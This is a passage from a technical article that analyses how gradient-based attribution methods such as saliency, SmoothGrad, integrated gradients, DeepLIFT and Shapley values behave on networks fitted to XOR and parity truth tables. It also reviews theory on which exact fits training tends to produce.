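The factor xᵢ·(1 − xᵢ) makes this term 0 at every corner, so adding it does not change the truth table. The term changes the slope with respect to xᵢ at v by t and leaves all other slopes at the corners unchanged.

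For example, suppose we want XOR to have the gradient (1, 1) at (1,0) and the correct gradient in the other three rows. The slope of x2 at (1,0) has to go from −1 to 1, so t = 2:

F(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 + 2·x1·x2·(1 − x2)²

Along the edge from (1,0) to (1,1), the output now rises from 1 to about 1.07 at x2 = 0.14 and then falls to 0. This rise of 0.07 is enough to reverse the sign of the slope at (1,0).

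A function of n inputs has one slope per input at each of the 2ⁿ corners, or n·2ⁿ slopes in total. With ten inputs, the truth table fixes the 1,024 outputs but none of the 10,240 slopes.

The change can be much smaller than in this example, and ReLUs can produce it. Choose a small height δ and a desired change of gradient t, which is now a list with one number per input. Let

h(x) = ReLU(δ − |x1 − v1| − … − |xₙ − vₙ|)

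This is a small pyramid of height δ over the corner v. The term added to the network is the linear function t·(x − v), limited to values between −h(x) and h(x). Close to v the limits have no effect, so the gradient there changes by exactly t. Where the distance from v, summed along the axes, is at least δ, the pyramid's height is 0, so the added term is also 0. If δ is less than 1, the term affects no other corner.

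Bertoin and colleagues list the identities that turn this into a ReLU network. They are |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, max(x, y) = (x + y + |x − y|)/2, and min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y).

The networks with and without the bump agree exactly at every corner and differ by at most δ elsewhere, but their gradients at v can differ by any amount. Testing at points between the corners therefore wouldn't distinguish the networks either, unless a test point fell within the bump.

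SmoothGrad gives some protection here. Its expected score is the slope of a blurred version of the network, and a bump of height δ can change that slope by at most about 0.8·δ/σ, which is about 0.05 for δ = 0.01 and σ = 0.15. SmoothGrad gives no such protection against wide bumps, such as c·x3·(1 − x3) with a large c.

All of this requires a network with more hidden units than it needs to compute XOR. A network with two hidden ReLUs can fit XOR in far fewer ways, so its gradients can vary less.

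### When a gradient is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove a similar result for functions of continuous inputs. They begin with the class of functions that a user considers possible. The prediction at some point x₀ rules out part of this class, and the gradient at x₀ may rule out more. The gradient is informative if, with positive probability over a random set of test points, the functions that remain can produce fewer combinations of predictions on those points than the functions that match the prediction alone.

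Their Theorem 5.2 states that gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions and for the class of all polynomials. They remain uninformative if only the size of the gradient is bounded. They become informative if the gradient's rate of change is also bounded, or if the functions are polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients.

The proof of the negative half also uses bumps. For functions with bounded gradients, the added term is a sine wave of height 1/k, confined to a ball around x₀ that contains none of the test points. Increasing k lowers the wave's height and raises its frequency, but leaves its slope at x₀ unchanged. A related result shows that gradients give no information about functions that are only within some small ε of linear, even though they fully describe exactly linear functions. Using gradients at any finite number of points does not help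 either.

The theorem does not apply directly to truth tables because it assumes that the inputs have a positive density, which means test points can fall in any region but have no chance of hitting a particular point. In a truth table, all of the probability is on the corners. The theorem's negative half still holds, because a bump around one corner can avoid the others. Eight of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs output 1 at (1,0). Each of the eight can be fitted exactly with gradient (1, 1) or (1, −1) at that corner, so neither gradient rules out any of them.

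With continuous inputs, if the gradient changes slowly, its value at x₀ constrains the function near x₀, where some test points may fall. With Boolean inputs, each corner is one unit from its nearest neighbors, so the constraint on their values depends on how much the gradient can change over that distance.

Suppose the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. The average slope along an edge of the square equals the discrete derivative, and the slope at the start of the edge can differ from that average by at most β/2. If β is less than 2, the slope of a decisive input must therefore have the same sign as the discrete derivative. The β/2 bound also follows from an inequality in the proof by Günther and colleagues.

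This condition is easy to meet for AND and OR, whose multilinear extensions have β = 1. Any exact fit of either function with β below 2 has the right signs for decisive inputs. For any exact fit of XOR, the average slope with respect to x1 is 1 along the edge where x2 = 0 and −1 along the edge where x2 = 1. At some value of x1, the slopes on the two edges must therefore differ by at least 2. Those two points are one unit apart, so β is at least 2 and the bound never guarantees a sign for XOR.

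If β is exactly 2, a network that fits XOR exactly must have the correct slopes everywhere. The slopes of opposite points must then differ by exactly 2 all along the edges, which forces the gradient to change at a constant rate across the square. The only function that does this and fits the table is x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. Exact fits with β only slightly above 2 must have nearly the same slopes. XOR thus allows much less extra curvature than AND or OR, whose fits can be almost twice as curved as necessary without getting a sign wrong.

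ReLU networks have no finite β, because their gradients jump at the kinks. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the user knows where the pieces are. On a truth table, this helps when two neighbouring corners lie in the same piece, because the slope between them then equals the discrete derivative. XOR isn't linear, so its four corners can't all lie in the same piece, and at least two of the four edges must cross between pieces.

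Another remedy in the same paper is to report the gradient together with a radius within which it changes slowly. This makes gradients informative for continuous inputs, but a radius of less than 1 doesn't reach the next corner. The ramp network would pass such a test easily because its gradient is constant within ¼ of every corner, but the gradient there is 0 regardless of the truth table.

Günther and colleagues ask only which functions a gradient rules out with certainty, and leave the probabilistic version of the question to future research. The probabilistic version matters more for trained networks, because training may reach some exact fits much more often than others.

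## Which gradients training produces

The XOR truth table doesn't determine a network's gradients at the corners, but training makes some exact fits more likely than others. Gradient descent starts from small random weights and reaches some fits much more readily. Theorists have described several of these tendencies. Their results concern weights and outputs rather than gradients with respect to the inputs, but they often specify the learned function well enough to calculate those gradients.

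### What an interpolated gradient could be

When Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues put the learned gradient of XOR down to interpolation from other features, they could have meant either of two things. The slope may depend on how the network joins the corners, as it did in all the hand-built examples above. Or it may come from another gate in the same formula. XOR on its own has no other gate to borrow from, so the second reading needs a larger formula, such as (x1 XOR x2) AND x3. Two ReLUs fit that formula exactly:

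F(x1, x2, x3) = ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) + ReLU(x2 − x1 + x3 − 1)

When x3 is 1 this is |x1 − x2|, and when x3 is 0 both ReLUs are off or exactly at 0. At (1,0,1) the gradient is (1, −1, 1), which matches the discrete derivatives. At (1,1,1) the output is 0. Flipping x1 or x2 changes it to 1 and flipping x3 does nothing, so the discrete derivatives are (−1, −1, 0). But both ReLUs are at their kinks, and software reports a gradient of (0, 0, 0). SmoothGrad gives (0, 0, 1), so the only input with a nonzero score is x3, the one whose flip doesn't change the output. This happens because each ReLU is on in half of the noisy copies and their slopes for x1 and x2 cancel.

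The error arises because the same two ReLUs compute both gates. A network that computed the XOR separately and then multiplied it by x3 would have every slope correct if its XOR part did. To test whether trained networks share units in this way, one could train some on the XOR alone and others on the longer formula, then compare the slopes of x1 and x2 in the rows where x3 is 1.

### The fit with the widest margin

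The most specific theory for XOR alone concerns the margin. A classifier's margin is its lowest score for the correct answer across the rows of the truth table. Multiplying the weights by 10 would increase the margin without changing any decision, so theorists divide the margin by the overall size of the weights and look for the network with the largest ratio. *Regularization Matters* (2018) argues that ReLU networks tend towards such solutions when trained on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, with a weak penalty on large weights.

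Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, describes the maximum-margin network for XOR with one hidden layer of ReLUs, no biases, and bits coded as −1 and 1. Every hidden unit responds to either the sum or the difference of the two relevant bits. With the four directions balanced and the output scaled to −1 and 1, the network for the target u1·u2, which is negated XOR, is

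F(u1, u2) = ½(|u1 + u2| − |u1 − u2|)

where each absolute value is a pair of ReLUs, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). Glasgow's labels have the opposite sign, which only reverses the output weights.

F has the size of whichever of u1 and u2 is closer to 0, and the sign of the product u1·u2. When both inputs are positive, F is the smaller of the two. Wright calls functions of this kind "gradient-sparse" because the output does not respond to one of the inputs.

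| Point (u1, u2) | Gradient of F | Gradient of u1·u2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0.9) | (0, 1) | (0.9, 1) |
| (1, 1.1) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (−½, ½) | (−1, 1) |

The last column is the gradient of the multilinear extension, so it gives the correct discrete derivatives at the two corners (halved for bits of −1 and 1). F's gradient has the right sign for both inputs at these corners and, by symmetry, at the other two, but it is always half the right size. Saliency would rank the inputs correctly, since both are decisive in every row and both get ½.

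However, these good scores depend on a kink. At (1,1), the two ReLUs that compute |u1 − u2| both receive 0, and their slopes cancel. Lowering u2 slightly gives all the relevance to u2, and raising it slightly gives it all to u1. SmoothGrad averages the two cases and returns (½, ½) again. As with the textbook network, rewriting the formula changes the result. If |z| is written as ReLU(2z) − z, the gradient at (1,1) becomes (1, 0).

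With bits of 0 and 1, and the output converted back to XOR, the same network is

½(1 − |x1 + x2 − 1|) + ½|x1 − x2|

Between the corners, this is exactly the average of two networks from the previous section, the textbook network and |x1 − x2|. Each is informative at only two corners, and their average gives the correct information at all four, at half strength.

### Why the slopes are only half as large as they should be

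The missing half follows from the lack of biases. If a ReLU network has none, multiplying all of its inputs by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Taking the derivative with respect to that number gives

u1·∂F/∂u1 + u2·∂F/∂u2 = F(u1, u2)

In a bias-free ReLU network, the gradient × input scores add up to the output. This identity holds for any number of layers, and also at kinks, because a ReLU that receives 0 contributes 0 to both sides whatever slope the software assigns to it. For the multilinear extension of XOR, u1·u2, the scores add up to 2·u1·u2. At a corner, this sum has magnitude 2, but for a network that fits XOR exactly it has magnitude 1. For parity of n inputs, the correct sum has magnitude n, so the slopes of a bias-free network that fits ten-input parity exactly average a tenth of the correct size, after correcting for sign.

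A different activation function removes the problem. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, study networks that raise each weighted sum to the power k instead of applying a ReLU, and train them on the parity of k relevant bits. They prove that in any maximum-margin network, each hidden unit gives the relevant bits weights of equal size, and every row of the table has the same margin. For k = 2 the hidden units can then only compute (u1 + u2)² and (u1 − u2)², and equal margins require them to carry equal total weight:

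(u1 + u2)² − (u1 − u2)² = 4·u1·u2

Scaled to outputs of −1 and 1, this function is the multilinear extension, so its slopes are correct everywhere. The preference for a wide margin is the same as before, but the hidden units have a different activation, so a result about margins alone does not determine the gradients. Few practical networks use a power activation whose exponent matches the number of relevant bits.

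### How close training gets

Glasgow proves that, on random d-bit inputs whose label depends on only two of the bits, ordinary stochastic gradient descent brings the expected loss close to 0 with roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors. She does not prove that training reaches a maximum-margin network, which is an ideal limit. Training goes through two phases.

In the first phase of training, the network's output is close to 0 and the hidden units hardly affect each other. A random weight vector in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in a useful direction. That part grows exponentially, while the part along the wrong diagonal shrinks. By the end of this phase, at least a tenth of the units point strongly in each of the four useful directions. In the second phase, these units dominate the output. Their input and output weights grow together, which speeds up their growth, and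 the weakest of the four groups catches up with the others.

Some weight remains on the irrelevant bits, and near a kink even a tiny weight can change the gradient. Suppose F has just its four ReLUs, each with small leftover weights on the irrelevant bits. At (1,1), whether the ReLU for u1 − u2 is on depends on those bits. If it is on and the ReLU for u2 − u1 is off, the gradient for the relevant bits is (0, 1), and in the reverse case it is (1, 0). Flipping an irrelevant bit could therefore move the whole score from one relevant bit to the other. In a wide network, if the leftover weights are as often positive as negative, about half the units in each group should be on, and the gradient should be near (½, ½) again. Saliency on XOR should therefore be less erratic in wide networks than in narrow ones.

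Training data that fill the space between the corners still leave the slopes at half size relative to the output. *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses this case. The inputs come from a normal distribution, and the label depends only on whether u1 and u2 have the same sign, so many examples lie very close to the boundary between the classes. The hidden units still gather into the same four directions, in groups of nearly equal strength, and the trained network misclassifies only points near the boundary. A balanced network of that form is again a multiple of F. The extra data specify the label between the corners but not how steeply the score should change there.

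### Small weights

Another line of theory allows biases and concerns the exact fit with the smallest weights. This matters in practice because many training procedures use weight decay, which penalises large weights. For a network with one hidden layer, the relevant measure is the R-norm. It is calculated by rescaling each hidden unit's input weights to length 1, moving the scale into the unit's output weight, and adding up the absolute output weights. Biases and any linear function added to the output are left out of this total. The R-norm of a function is the smallest total among all such networks, of any width, that produce it.

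For two inputs, this preference does not favor good gradients over bad ones. The functions |u1 + u2| − 1 and 1 − |u1 − u2| both fit u1·u2 exactly, and each has an R-norm of 2√2, or about 2.83. So does F, which is their average. No exact fit has a smaller R-norm. For any exact fit, multiplying the output in each row by u1·u2 and averaging over the four rows gives 1. The linear part contributes 0 to this average, and a ReLU with input weights of length 1 contributes at most √2/4 times its absolute output weight, so the absolute output weights must add up to at least 4/√2 = 2√2.

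Any weighted average of the two functions can be computed with equally small weights. If the first function has weight λ in the average and each absolute value is written as two ReLUs, both slopes have size λ at the corners where the bits match and 1 − λ where they differ. Their signs are correct when λ is strictly between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the network is the textbook network, which has a wrong sign at (1, −1), so small weights alone do not rule out wrong signs.

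With many inputs, the preference distinguishes between exact fits. *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias* (Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford, 2022) studies the parity of d bits. The smallest R-norm among all exact fits grows in proportion to d. Among exact fits that are ridge functions, which depend only on a single weighted sum of the inputs, it grows in proportion to d^1.5. A ridge function has to rise and fall about d times along its one direction, which requires steep slopes.

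Ridge functions have the worst kind of gradient for parity. Their gradient is always a multiple of the same weight vector, so the relative scores of the inputs are the same at every corner, and the signs either all flip together or stay the same. Parity's discrete derivatives have different sign patterns at different corners, so a ridge function's gradient can't match them everywhere. Training should avoid ridge functions if it keeps the weights small and d is large.

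But avoiding them is not sufficient. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that a cost proportional to d is possible by building a network from many narrow bumps. For each vector w of −1s and 1s, they add a triangular bump that has height 1 where w·u = 0 and falls to 0 where w·u is −1 or 1. When d is even, w·u is even at every corner, so a bump affects only the corners where w·u = 0. With suitable signs and scaling, the bumps sum to parity.

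Every corner is then at the top of every bump that reaches it. The bumps for w and −w have opposite slopes there, so the reported gradient is 0 for all inputs at all corners, whatever derivative the software uses at a kink. This network's weights are within a constant factor of the smallest possible, yet its saliency scores are all 0. For two inputs, its weight size is four times the minimum, so minimizing weight size would favor F. For large d, bounds that ignore constant factors don't determine whether the fit with the smallest weights has slopes like those of F or like those of the bumps.

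### Low degree and low sensitivity

Neural networks also tend to learn simple functions. It would be convenient if this tendency led them to the multilinear extension, which is a simple polynomial with the right slopes. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) make the tendency precise in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*. They train networks on only part of a truth table and examine their outputs on the missing rows. Many functions fit the training rows, and networks tend to learn the one with the least weight on the high-degree terms of its Fourier expansion. Abbe and colleagues prove this for three simple kinds of model, two of which are linear in their inputs, and observe the same tendency in Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Very large learning rates weaken this tendency.

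Their example is the majority vote of three bits, when the first two are never both −1 in training. Majority has a term of degree three, but a function of degree two matches it on all the remaining rows, and they predict that the network will learn that function. For XOR with the row (1,1) missing, the same reasoning predicts x1 + x2, which fits the other three rows and has degree one. Its slopes are (1, 1) everywhere. At (1,0) this is wrong for x2, whose slope should be negative, but the row that would have shown this is missing. Attribution on an incomplete table can therefore fail because the network has learned a different function.

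When the truth table is complete, a preference for low-degree functions does not determine the gradients. Abbe and colleagues define degree only for functions on the corners, and exactly one such function matches a full table. Extending the preference to real-valued polynomials would not determine the gradients either, because more than one polynomial of degree two fits XOR exactly. For example, x1 + x2 − 2x1x2 has gradient (1, 1) at (0,0) and (1, −1) at (1,0), while (x1 − x2)² has gradients (0, 0) and (2, −2) at those points.

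*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) reports a related bias toward low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at a corner is the number of decisive inputs there. For sufficiently long inputs, almost every setting of a Transformer's weights gives a function with sensitivity 0 at some corner, and the bias persists after training. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity at every corner, so a Transformer trained on the parity of long strings will generally not fit it exactly, and a gradient of 0 at some corner might correctly describe what the Transformer has learned.

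### The choice of output

Classifiers usually turn their final score, called the logit, into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One can compute the gradient of either, and the two can be very different in size. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p)·∂z/∂xᵢ

At p = 0.999 the factor is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001. The maximum-margin network gives this probability at (1,1) when it is scaled up until its logit there is 6.9. The gradient of the logit is then (3.45, 3.45), but the gradient of the probability is only about (0.003, 0.003). Flipping either input would change the probability from 0.999 to 0.001, an average slope of about 0.5 over the distance of 2. The gradient understates that slope by a factor of about 145, an effect called saturation.

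Within a single row, saturation multiplies every input's score by the same factor, so the inputs' ranking and shares of the total stay the same. The factor differs between rows, however. With equal logit slopes, a row in which the network is 90% confident gets scores 90 times as large as a row in which it is 99.9% confident. An average of the raw scores over the truth table therefore mostly reflects the rows where the network is least confident.

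Further training makes this worse. Cross-entropy never reaches 0, so without a penalty on the weights the logits can keep growing after every row is correct, and the slopes of the probability shrink towards 0. If one explains its probability instead of its logit, a well-trained classifier therefore approaches the behaviour of the ramp network in the previous section, which is flat around every corner. In 32-bit arithmetic the slope p(1 − p) can become exactly 0, because the computer rounds p to 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. This doesn't happen in rows with output 0, because the computer can store a very small p, so inputs in half the XOR table could get tiny scores while those in the other half get scores of exactly 0.

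Some networks that learn logic have no useful gradients. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (Elser and Lal, 2026) trains networks in which every unit outputs only −1 or 1. It replaces the loss with a set of constraints, including a minimum margin for each unit, and the trained network is usually equivalent to a circuit of simple gates. On random five-layer logic circuits with 32 inputs, 256 training examples were enough to bring accuracy on new inputs close to 100%, while gradient descent on a standard network showed no sign of reaching that accuracy. A unit that jumps between −1 and 1 has a slope of 0 wherever its slope is defined, so the networks that recovered the logic best would get saliency scores of 0 for every input.

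### Training with and without noise

In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained two networks on XOR with different amounts of input noise. Each network had two hidden layers of two units, used the smooth activation function tanh, and was trained on logits with cross-entropy. The noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for one network and 0.001 for the other, so the second network's training inputs were all very close to the four corners.

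Both networks gave the right answer at all four corners after thresholding, but they differed considerably between and beyond the corners. The network trained with more noise had a decision boundary close to the ideal one, which divides the plane along x1 = ½ and x2 = ½. The other network's boundary had a quite different shape. The researchers also removed units and connections from each network and found several smaller networks that still got all four corners right. These smaller networks differed only at other inputs, and they differed more when the original network had trained almost without noise.

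The experiment confirms that the freedom in the truth table matters for networks trained in the ordinary way, not only for hand-built ones. It did not measure gradients, and a better boundary need not mean better gradients. At a noise level of 0.2, only about 0.6% of the noisy copies of a given input value cross ½. Nearly all the copies of a corner should therefore get the same answer as the corner, and a network that learned this perfectly would have a gradient of 0 there. Noise may still help by removing erratic bends near the corners, which is why some researchers consider it as a remedy.

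### A missing measurement

The detailed predictions above all concern networks with one hidden layer. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), an overview of related theory, describes the same early alignment of hidden units with a few directions when the initial weights are small, but calls the extension to ReLU networks with more than two layers "widely open". The networks of Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues had six layers of 20 units, so we cannot assume that their slopes on XOR were half the right size or even had the right signs.

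Measuring them would settle the matter, but a literature search found no experiment that compares a trained network's input gradients with the discrete derivatives corner by corner. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues compared saliency with the degree of responsibility, which is a different quantity. The closest relative of the missing experiment concerns weights instead of inputs. Tran (2026), in *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube*, trains networks whose weights are all −1 or 1 and needs to know how much the loss would change if a weight flipped. Computing this exactly takes one extra run of the network per weight, so Tran estimates all the changes from a single backward pass:

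change in loss ≈ −2·wᵢ·∂L/∂wᵢ

For the maximum-margin network at (1,1), the same estimate gives a drop of 1 in the output when the input u1 is flipped, but the actual drop is 2. Tran's method uses only the signs and ranking of the estimates, so halving them all would do no harm, but a wrong sign would.

For Boolean inputs, an exact comparison of a network's gradients with its discrete derivatives takes little compute. Flipping one input gives another row of the network's input-output table, so the 4,096 outputs of a network with twelve inputs are enough to calculate all of its discrete derivatives. One backward pass per row gives the gradients for comparison.

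## Integrated gradients on XOR

Integrated gradients (IG) uses the slopes along the whole line from a baseline to the input, not just the slope at one corner. If both ends of the line are corners, the truth table fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum divides among the inputs still depends on the network's behaviour between the corners.

### Completeness

Let g(t) be the network's output at the point that lies a fraction t of the way from the baseline x′ to the input x. By the chain rule,

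g′(t) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating both sides from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the change in output on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right:

F(x) − F(x′) = Σᵢ IGᵢ(x)

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the change in output from the baseline x′ to x. An input with the same value in x and x′ always scores 0, because its integral is multiplied by the difference between those values. If the baseline is a neighbouring corner, the one input that differs therefore gets the whole change in output. For any model that matches the Boolean function exactly at the corners, that change is the discrete derivative, with its sign reversed if the input went from 1 to 0. IG approximates this number using many gradients, although subtracting one output from the other gives it exactly.

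The derivation assumes that the partial derivatives exist along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues require a continuous function whose partial derivatives are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, which for two inputs means a set with no area. A straight line has no area, so a function can meet this condition and still have a kink along the entire path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give the example max(x1, x2) with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The two inputs are equal at every point of the path, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on it and IG is undefined.

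On bits, max(x1, x2) fits OR exactly, so this is a practical problem for truth tables. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how it handles ties. If the maximum is written as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 and the derivative of ReLU at 0 is set to 0, x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. A library that splits ties evenly gives each input ½. Both pairs of scores add up to 1, as completeness requires.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG on a ReLU network is the limit of IG on smoothed versions of the network, provided the path meets the kinks only on a set of measure zero. The smoothed versions replace each ReLU with ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, and the limit is taken as α goes to infinity.

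Scores are also unstable when the path runs close to a kink. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that for ReLU networks a small change in the input can change the scores disproportionately. The network |x1 − x2|, which fits XOR exactly, is similarly sensitive to the baseline. On the path from (0,0) to (1,1), the slopes of its two ReLUs cancel and the scores are (0, 0). On the path from (0.01, 0) to (1,1), x1 is greater than x2 until the endpoint, so the gradient is (1, −1) and the scores are (0.99, −1).

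For a smooth function, the same theorem limits how much the scores can change. If no slope exceeds M and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, each score changes by at most M + L/2 per unit of movement in the input, for inputs between 0 and 1. For the multilinear extension of XOR, x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, M is 1 and L is 2, so moving the input by 0.01 changes each score by at most 0.02.

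### Cancellation at (1,1)

Take the multilinear extension with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1). The path consists of the points (t, t), where both slopes are 1 − 2t. They start at 1, fall to 0 halfway and end at −1:

IG1 = IG2 = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2t) dt = 0

Along the integration path to (1,1), the output rises from 0 to ½ and then returns to 0. Each input's share of the rise cancels its share of the fall, so both inputs score 0, even though flipping either one at (1,1) would change the output.

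For the input (1,0), the path is (t, 0). The slope for x1 is 1 along the whole path, so x1 scores 1. x2 stays at its baseline, so it scores 0, although flipping it would change the output from 1 to 0.

Of XOR, AND and OR, only XOR has scores that cancel. The multilinear extensions of AND and OR have no negative slopes on the unit square, so their scores cannot cancel. However, AND can also give a decisive input a score of 0. At (1,0), x2 is decisive but scores 0, as does any input at its baseline value. At (1,1), AND and OR both give each input a score of ½, which is arguably too high for OR because neither input is decisive there.

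Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed the cancellation in a neural network representing XOR. With a baseline of zeros, the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) got identical IG scores. They used the example to motivate Integrated Hessians, a method that scores pairs of input variables.

The rows (0,0) and (1,1) get the same scores for different reasons. At (0,0) the input is the baseline, so both scores are 0 for any network. At (1,1) completeness only guarantees that the scores add up to 0. If the network is symmetric in x1 and x2, IG also gives the two inputs equal scores, so both are 0. The textbook network is symmetric because its output depends only on x1 + x2.

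Whether attributions of (0, 0) for the input (1, 1) are a mistake depends on the question being asked. IG divides the change in output from the baseline among the inputs, and at (1, 1) there is no change to divide. It is a mistake to read a score of 0 as meaning that the input doesn't matter.

This is also common in parity functions with more inputs. Suppose an input has k ones and the baseline is all zeros. At a fraction t of the way along the path, the slope of the multilinear extension with respect to each input that is 1 is (1 − 2t)^(k−1). Its integral over the path is 1/k if k is odd and 0 if k is even. In ten-input parity, 512 of the 1,024 rows have an even number of ones, so every input in those rows scores 0. In a row with nine ones, each of the nine scores 1/9 and the tenth input scores 0, although flipping any of the ten would change the output.

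### The same zeros from DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT's basic version, the Rescale rule, replaces each ReLU's slope with a ratio of changes. A version of the chain rule then combines these ratios, which Shrikumar and colleagues call multipliers. For the textbook network, ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the calculation is:

| | First ReLU | Second ReLU |
|---|---|---|
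| Its input at (0,0) | 0 | −1 |
| Its input at (1,1) | 2 | 1 |
| Change in its input | 2 | 2 |
| Change in its output | 2 | 1 |
| Multiplier | 1 | ½ |
| Output weight | 1 | −2 |
| Multiplier × output weight | 1 | −1 |

DeepLIFT gives the same scores as IG at (1,1) and (1,0). Both inputs enter both ReLUs with weight 1, so at (1,1) each input has a total multiplier of 1 − 1 = 0 and a score of 0. At (1,0), the second ReLU's output stays at 0, so the total multiplier is 1 and the scores are (1, 0).

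The agreement follows from the symmetry of this network and from DeepLIFT's version of completeness. More general results don't guarantee it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the Rescale rule and IG coincide for certain architectures in the limit of small steps from the baseline, but a step between corners has length at least 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out a weakness of their Rescale rule, which gives all the credit for min(x1, x2) to the smaller input. On bits, the minimum is AND, and the inputs are tied at (1,1). If the network computes the minimum as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2), the ReLU's input is 0 at both the baseline and (1,1), so the rule's ratio of output change to input change is 0/0. Shrikumar and colleagues advise using the gradient in such cases. If the ReLU's gradient at 0 is set to 0, as is usual, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0, even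 though AND is symmetric in its inputs.

DeepLIFT has a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. It doesn't change the result for the textbook XOR network, because at (1,1) both inputs raise the sum that enters each ReLU. The cancellation happens later, when the network combines the outputs of the two ReLUs.

### What the baseline changes

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, work out the scores of a product of two variables for any start and end point. Each variable scores its own change times the average of the other variable's two values. Applied to the multilinear extension of XOR, this gives

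IG1 = (x1 − x1′) · (1 − x2 − x2′)
IG2 = (x2 − x2′) · (1 − x1 − x1′)

| Input | Baseline (0,0) | Baseline (1,1) | Baseline (½,½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−¼, −¼) |
| (0,1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (¼, ¼) |
| (1,0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (¼, ¼) |
| (1,1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−¼, −¼) |

At the input (1,0), integrated gradients attributes the entire output to x1 with a baseline of zeros and to x2 with a baseline of ones. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the network's output is close to 0. Both baselines meet this criterion, so it doesn't determine which to use.

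With the midpoint (½,½) as the baseline, both inputs get scores of the same size in every row, which suits XOR because flipping either input always changes the output. Unusually, the sign of a score shows whether the output is above or below ½, so it is the same for both inputs. Dividing each score by xᵢ − ½ recovers the average slope along the path. At (1,0) this gives (½, −½), which has the same signs as the discrete derivatives and half their size.

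IG doesn't depend on how the bits are coded, provided the baseline is converted along with the input. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list this property among their axioms, with the example of a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius. But many implementations use a vector of zeros as the default baseline, which is a corner if the bits are 0 and 1 but the midpoint if they are −1 and 1. Two people who explain the same function with the same default can therefore report (0, 0) and (−¼, −¼) for the same row.

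The disadvantage of the midpoint baseline is that (½,½) isn't in the truth table, so functions that fit XOR exactly can have different values there. The multilinear extension outputs ½, the textbook network outputs 1 and |x1 − x2| outputs 0. For the input (1,0), the scores must therefore add up to ½, 0 and 1 respectively. The scores for |x1 − x2| are (½, ½). For the textbook network, the path from (½,½) to (1,0) runs along the peak, where x1 + x2 = 1, so the scores depend on the derivative that the software uses for ReLU at 0. If that derivative is c, the scores are ((1 − 2c)/2, −(1 − 2c)/2), which add up to 0 for any c. They are (½, −½) for c = 0 and (−½, ½) for c = 1, while smoothing the ReLUs as above gives (0, 0) in the limit.

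IG with the midpoint as its baseline does better on the maximum-margin network, which is the average of those two networks. This network's slopes at the corners are only half as large as they should be, but it outputs ½ at the midpoint, and its IG scores equal those of the multilinear extension in all four rows.

Users who don't want to choose a single baseline can average the scores from several. Lundstrom and colleagues mention a TensorFlow tutorial that does this with a black and a white image. The equivalent for XOR is to average the scores from the baselines (0,0) and (1,1), which gives (½, ½) at (0,1) and (1,0) but still (0, 0) in the other two rows. For the multilinear extension, averaging over all four corners gives the same scores as using the midpoint as the baseline.

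Lundstrom and colleagues extend completeness to such averages, so the scores add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. Using the corners as baselines also limits how much the scores depend on the network's behaviour between corners. For the input (1,0), the baselines (0,0) and (1,1) are neighbouring corners, so they give the same scores for every network that fits XOR exactly. The baseline (1,0) is the input itself and gives zeros. Only the quarter of the average that comes from (0,1) can differ between these networks.

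### The link to the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a network, it is computed by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. An input's Shapley value is the change in output when that input is switched, averaged over every possible order. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls this version baseline Shapley because an absent input takes its baseline value.

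For XOR with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), the two variables can switch from 0 to 1 in either order. If x1 switches first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and x2 then lowers it to 0, so the attributions are (1, −1). The other order gives (−1, 1). The average is (0, 0), the same as IG.

Guillermo Owen proved in 1972 that integrating the partial derivatives of the multilinear extension along the main diagonal of the cube gives the Shapley value, as *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) summarises. IG on the multilinear extension from all zeros to all ones is therefore the Shapley value.

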